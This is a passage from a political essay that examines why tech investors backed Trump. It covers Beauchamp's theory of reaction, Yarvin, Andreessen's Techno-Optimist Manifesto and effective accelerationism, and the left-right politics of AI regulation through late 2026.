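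The third explanation is that supporting Trump continued a fight between chief executives and their own workers. During Trump's first term, engineers at the big tech companies protested against sexism at work and refused to build tools for the military and for immigration enforcement. Some walked out or joined unions. Companies also hired "trust and safety" staff to moderate what users posted, who sometimes put preventing public harm ahead of profit. LPE Project, a forum for left-leaning legal scholars, argues that chief executives saw this collective power as a threat and began to resist it, for example by restricting the company-wide meetings and chat channels where staff spoke freely. This is plausible for executives like Musk, who fired much of Twitter's staff after buying the company. It works less well for Andreessen and Sacks, who are investors and employ far fewer people, although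 the companies they own shares in had the same troubles.

In interviews about his book, Beauchamp discusses voters' motives at length but says very little about investors'. He came closest when he spoke to The Lever about rich funders who have a lot to lose from change. That explanation combines self-interest with attachment to rank, and it could hold even if none of the funders had read Yarvin. He also told Field that people on the new right see liberalism as cultural aggression against people like them, so even their own attacks feel like self-defense. Beauchamp wasn't talking about executives, but this description would fit those who thought their own staff had turned against them well.

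He would probably favor the explanation based on employees, or a mix of that and conviction, over the one based on taxes and antitrust. Engineers who demand a say in what their company builds are challenging a hierarchy, and his theory is about how people respond to such challenges. But a company isn't a democracy, and an owner who cancels the staff meeting doesn't affect anyone's right to vote. He becomes a reactionary in Beauchamp's sense only if he decides that voters are a problem too. Thiel said something like that publicly. There is no comparable evidence for most of the others, and self-interest and resentment together explain their behavior well enough.

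### An open enemy of democracy

In Beauchamp's theory, reactionaries disguise their politics as democratic to win elections. Yarvin's open call for a monarch is less of a problem for this theory than it appears, because he has never needed to win an election. He needs readers, and shocking people has helped him attract them.

The politicians who borrow from Yarvin do need votes, and they change what they borrow. Vance and Masters took up the mass dismissal of civil servants but left out the king. Without him, the proposal sounds democratic, because it lets an elected president control the government that voters chose him to run. Beauchamp's theory could therefore describe a division of labor in which a blogger says openly what a candidate has to rephrase. This extends his argument, and it has a weakness that Oliver Traldi's defense of Schedule F already exposed. Someone can sincerely want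 officials to obey the president without wanting a monarch, and so have nothing to disguise. Telling a president to defy the Supreme Court is harder to defend, because courts are among the few institutions that can stop a government from making itself impossible to remove.

Yarvin's arguments have also become more democratic in tone. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Astral Codex Ten has followed neoreaction since its early years, argues that Yarvin abandoned his original theory. The blog quotes an interview in which Yarvin says that democracy isn't so much bad as "very weak", because mass immigration continues although large majorities oppose it. A few sentences later, he tells the interviewer that educated readers who fear populism already agree with him, since they want experts and judges to make policy. That argument against majority rule conflicts with his complaint that the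 system ignores what majorities want.

In his early posts, Yarvin described a state that would end mass politics by giving the public nothing to vote on. Its executive would answer to shareholders, which is nearly the opposite of a president who rose by exciting crowds. If Alexander is right, Yarvin has moved toward the sort of politician Beauchamp wrote about, one who claims to speak for a majority that the system has cheated. The change also weakens the idea that neoreaction guided the tech right toward Trump, because Trump's success seems to have pulled neoreaction toward him.

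### The visa quarrel and Musk's exit

The alliance came under strain before Trump took office. In December 2024 he chose Sriram Krishnan, an Indian American investor, as an adviser on AI, and the activist Laura Loomer objected loudly, as The Dispatch's *A MAGA Schism* describes. The argument spread to H-1B visas for skilled foreigners. Vivek Ramaswamy, whom Trump had picked to lead DOGE with Musk, then wrote a post criticizing American culture for celebrating mediocrity, and many of Trump's supporters took it as an insult. Axios' *MAGA civil war breaks out over American "mediocrity" culture* (2024) described the movement as deeply contradictory, because it had risen through the white working class but was now controlled by billionaires, many of them immigrants.

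Critics of the visas soon accused Musk of limiting the reach of their accounts on X, formerly Twitter. Mike Cernovich, a popular right-wing commentator, responded, "Never insult the monarch", referring to Musk. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the alliance had rested on a shared belief that Democrats and social media companies were censoring conservatives.

Trump sided with Musk and Ramaswamy within days. In *The DOGE Bros Win a Battle Against the MAGA Faithful*, Joan Walsh (2024) wondered whether that would last. It didn't, and in September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions. The Dispatch had called the talk of civil war overblown, and it was right in that neither side left the coalition; both waited for Trump to decide.

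Beauchamp had raised this weakness with Field, without mentioning the visas. He asked whether the new right's factions could stay together once Trump was gone. Each believes that its vision is the truth and that dissenters are heretics, whereas liberals at least have habits for living with disagreement. Field agreed that the divisions were a real vulnerability, but thought the movement would more likely survive in scattered form in the states. In *The Reactionary Right is Not a Monolith*, the political scientist Henry Farrell describes an even sharper conflict. One faction longs for a stable society with shared values and another wants to speed up change regardless of what it destroys, so any step toward one goal is a step away from the other. The Argument warns against overstating this conflict and disputes that the tech right and Trump's populists are natural opponents.

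Musk broke with Trump in June 2025. He had given close to $300 million to help elect Trump, according to Michigan Public's *Tech journalist says Trump and Musk intense feud is 'worrisome'* (2025), and had then led DOGE as a White House adviser. He stepped back on friendly terms at the end of May. About a week later, according to the technology magazine Reboot, he was calling Trump's main tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination", and the two men were trading insults in public.

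In *What the inevitable end of the Trump-Musk partnership says about the shifting influences in the White House*, Anstead (2025) interprets the break as a clash between billionaires who want a smaller government and a hard right that wants a bigger, more authoritarian one. The distinction is useful, but Musk spent months helping Trump expand presidential power over the agencies before breaking with him over the budget. The four men in the video also agreed on presidential power, but Beauchamp made that point about intellectuals, and applying it to Musk is an inference.

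The break fits less well with the idea that the tech right had captured the government. The economist Noah Smith wrote in Noahpinion that the group was making little headway, and compared its members to the businessmen who railed against the New Deal in the 1930s. He thought their aims matched neither the public mood nor the priorities of Trump's activists. Hanania had rated rich allies above intellectuals, yet Musk, the richest of them, couldn't stop a spending bill. Musk's power in Washington had depended entirely on an elected president's favor, unlike that of the chief executive Yarvin had in mind.

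Reboot predicted that DOGE would outlast the friendship, and for a few months it did. In November 2025 Scott Kupor, who had come from Andreessen's investment firm to head the federal personnel office, said that DOGE no longer existed as a centralized body. Musk was back at the White House for a dinner that month.

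## Techno-optimism, accelerationism and AI regulation

Besides visas and spending cuts, the tech right wanted Trump's government to leave AI alone. The New York Review of Books traced several technology executives' support for Trump in 2024 to one item in the Republican platform, a promise to end the Democrats' "crackdown" on cryptocurrency and repeal Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

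Andreessen published the best-known defense of this attitude, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto," in October 2023. It is hard to find any statement by Beauchamp on the manifesto, effective accelerationism, AI risk or Trump's AI policy.

### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) starts from the claim that societies grow or die. Economic growth, he writes, can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going forever.

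Andreessen argues that technology needs free markets to do this because, as the economist Friedrich Hayek held, no central planner can gather all the scattered knowledge that prices reflect. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value their inventions create, and concludes that innovation in a market is philanthropic by a ratio of fifty to one. But the estimate comes from productivity figures for American business as a whole, which leave out harms such as pollution, so it can't show that any particular technology is good for the public.

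Marc Andreessen argues that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, so slowing it down will cause deaths. He calls deaths that a missing AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He doesn't count anyone who might die because AI is developed too quickly. By the same reasoning, a regulator who makes a company test a drug before selling it would be committing murder, whatever the tests find.

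Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He opposes monopolies, bureaucracy, deference to tradition, credentialed experts who answer to nobody, and what he describes as a six-decade campaign of demoralization under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "social responsibility", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". Existential risk doesn't belong on that list, because the claim that advanced AI could kill everyone is either true or false, and Andreessen treats it as a sign of low morale. He had argued against the claim a few months earlier in *Why AI Will Save the World*, saying that AI isn't alive and so has no goals of its own, and the manifesto adds nothing to that argument.

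Two of Andreessen's borrowings come from writers hostile to liberal democracy. One of these writers is the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, whose Futurist Manifesto of 1909 glorified speed and war, and who helped write the Fascist program ten years later. Marinetti wrote that poetry should be a violent assault on the unknown. Andreessen repeats the sentence with "technology" in place of "poetry", attributing it only to a manifesto of another time and place.

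Andreessen takes the term "techno-capital machine", meaning technology and markets working together, from the British philosopher Nick Land, who also gave Yarvin's school of thought its other name, the Dark Enlightenment. *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?*, a podcast from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, explains that Land wants to replace liberal democracy with more authoritarian government, and to abandon humanism so that technology and capitalism can accelerate. Land expected the machine to escape human control and found the prospect thrilling, while Andreessen insists that it serves people.

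Marinetti and Land both appear in the list of "patron saints" at the end of the manifesto. So do the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the liberal economist Brad DeLong, so a place on the list doesn't prove that Andreessen shares someone's politics. He says that techno-optimism isn't a political philosophy and that its followers may be on the left or the right. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejected this the day after the manifesto was published. Meyer is clearly right, since Andreessen names socialism and central planning among his enemies. Andreessen hasn't moved on from the manifesto either. On January 1, 2026, his firm reposted a 2023 conversation about it, Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

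### Effective accelerationism

Techno-optimism is a belief about where progress comes from. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible and opposes efforts to slow it. An anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, and several people replied asking what it was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Jezos later turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. The movement's name is a play on effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much of the research on AI safety.

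Verdon's reasons for accelerating technology are stranger than Andreessen's. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), he and a co-author argued from thermodynamics that the universe favors civilizations that capture and use more energy. They thought people should help this process along and did not particularly mind whether intelligence remained biological. Andreessen judges machines by what they do for human beings, whereas an accelerationist who took Verdon literally could be content for machines to replace us.

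Techno-optimism and accelerationism overlap a great deal in practice. Andreessen says in his manifesto that he believes in accelerationism, and he lists Beff Jezos as one of its patron saints. Few people who adopted the e/acc label seem to have cared about the physics. In Marketplace's *Trump’s election syncs up with tech backlash against gloom and guilt*, Nadia Asparouhova, a writer who has followed the movement, describes e/acc as an umbrella term for small groups that formed in tech after public opinion turned against the industry in the mid-2010s. Asparouhova doesn't consider it a coherent ideology.

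Still, the distinction matters for policy, because a techno-optimist can support safety testing that makes a useful technology more likely to succeed, while someone who thinks any delay is harmful can't easily do so. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* criticizes e/acc for offering people only one choice, to accelerate or die, and for dismissing doubters as "decels" and "doomers". The slogans deserve this criticism, but they don't amount to an authoritarian program, and much of e/acc is jokes on social media.

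### Is the manifesto reactionary?

The manifesto would fit Beauchamp's theory only if it defended a social hierarchy and put preserving it ahead of letting voters decide. Contempt for regulators isn't enough, because someone who supports democracy can feel it too.

Most of the evidence that it fits comes from what Andreessen said later. According to Jacobin's *Marc Andreessen’s Manifesto for Rule by the Few* (2025), he has repeatedly cited the "iron law of oligarchy", the German sociologist Robert Michels's theory that a small elite ends up running every complex organization, even one with democratic ideals. Andreessen said the law "basically says democracy is fake". Jacobin, a socialist magazine, sees this as an excuse for putting Silicon Valley's "builders" in charge and ignoring democratic oversight of technology, and compares the reasoning to Mussolini's. The New Republic's *How the Tech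 World Turned Evil* quotes the murder line and several of the named enemies as part of a broader argument that the industry's leaders would rather destroy democracy than let the government restrain them.

On this reading, the hierarchy is one of wealth, with founders and investors at the top, and the threat to it is a public that wants a say in what they build. Beauchamp does count wealth among the hierarchies that reactionaries defend. Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is murder also supports this reading. If the claim is true, a majority that votes to slow AI has voted for murder, and it is hard to see why anyone should respect the result. Andreessen doesn't draw that conclusion, but he has no obvious way to avoid it.

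The iron law is weaker evidence than Jacobin suggests. Michels described what happens in organizations, and people who accept his description have drawn opposite lessons from it. The political writer James Burnham, another of Andreessen's patron saints, thought that since some elite will always rule, freedom depends on rival elites that can oppose and replace one another, which is a case for competitive elections. If Andreessen agrees with Burnham, "democracy is fake" is a cynical remark about who really governs. It becomes reactionary in Beauchamp's sense only if he also says that voters shouldn't be able to remove the elite.

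The manifesto offers less support for Jacobin's argument. Andreessen writes that technology doesn't care about anyone's race, religion or gender, and he sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable. He wants liberal democracies to be technologically strong so that they don't lose to autocracies. He criticizes experts for being unelected, which doesn't imply that he opposes elections. He also wants rapid change, which Beauchamp's reactionaries are trying to stop.

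The economist Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto with a couple of disagreements. In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, he welcomes it as a cure for the gloom of the 2010s, then restates the idea in his own terms, separating the expectation that technology will advance quickly from the judgment that its advance is good. Neither is about who should rule. Smith's endorsement shows that a liberal can accept most of the manifesto without giving up democracy, but it isn't evidence of what Andreessen himself wants.

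Henry Farrell's criticism fits Andreessen's manifesto better than the charge of oligarchy does. In Programmable Mutter's *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right*, he argues that open inquiry and market-driven progress need an open society, and that a movement organized around its enemies undermines the conditions it depends on. He compares the movement's worship of markets and AI to the faith in state planning that Hayek attacked. Farrell's complaint is about intolerance, and a person can be intolerant without being a reactionary. Judging by the manifesto alone, Andreessen is better described as intolerant than as reactionary.

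### Left and right on AI in 2026

In February 2025, accelerationists seemed to be on the right and AI safety advocates on the left. Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. Andreessen had made the same point in 2023, when he compared executives who asked for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition.

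Within months, Vance's own party showed that this picture was incomplete. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws that the administration's allies had put into Trump's tax and spending bill. According to City Journal, a large part was played by Bannon and the activist lawyer Mike Davis, who called the measure an "AI amnesty" for big technology companies. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* puts Sacks and Andreessen in a camp of true believers in AI. It includes among their opponents people who share Bannon's fear of "technofeudalism", in which wealthy technology owners use AI to control everybody else. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, argued in The Free Press in June 2026 that AI will control people if they don't control it.

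The companies don't divide neatly either. In a column for Vox, Eric Levitz placed them along a line between accelerationists and "doomers". He wrote that Anthropic wanted AI's progress to be managed carefully, while OpenAI, Meta and Google were closer to the accelerationists. But when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Musk's support is especially hard to fit into a simple division, because nobody did more to bring the tech right into Trump's government. Nolan (2026), in *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing*, reported that technology leaders still disagreed about who should regulate AI, and that the administration and its allies were turning the issue into a culture war.

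In November Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. Some people on the other side of politics are just as suspicious of AI executives. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls their apocalyptic warnings misdirection and says they talk like passive witnesses to a danger they are creating. The capture charge is plausible for rules that mainly burden small competitors, but less convincing for a power to stop training at the largest companies, because that power would fall first on Anthropic itself.

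The administration, meanwhile, has regulated AI a good deal. Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote that a powerful new model had made officials reconsider their scorn for AI safety. In June 2026 an executive order set up voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as de facto licensing. The White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating models, which Techdirt considers a worse version of the Biden plan that had helped drive investors to Trump. The comparison is hostile but hard to dismiss, because venture capitalists who supported Trump to escape government review of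 AI models now have a review whose rules are secret.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has even less to do with accelerationism. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and said military contractors could no longer do business with it. Semafor's *Hours after Pentagon bans Anthropic, OpenAI strikes defense deal* reports that OpenAI endorsed the Pentagon's plans the same day. The government normally reserves the supply-chain risk designation for companies from hostile countries, and R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* calls its use against an American company unprecedented.

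Dean Ball, who had advised Trump's White House on AI until the previous summer, was among the most alarmed critics. He saw the designation as close to a tyrannical attack on private property, and in The Ringer's *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026) he treats the episode as a sign that the government isn't ready for what AI is becoming. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one in September, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

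The left has been slow to take up AI safety. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left as a movement largely refused to engage with AI and left the debate to the right. That had begun to change by the November 2026 elections. Marwick (2026), in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, reports that winning Democrats across the country campaigned against big technology companies. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from Michigan, called for a federal agency to regulate the most advanced models, and Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship after promising a moratorium on data centers. Ballot measures to restrict data centers also passed overwhelmingly in many places. But voters can oppose data centers because of electricity bills or a dislike of billionaires without worrying about losing control of AI.
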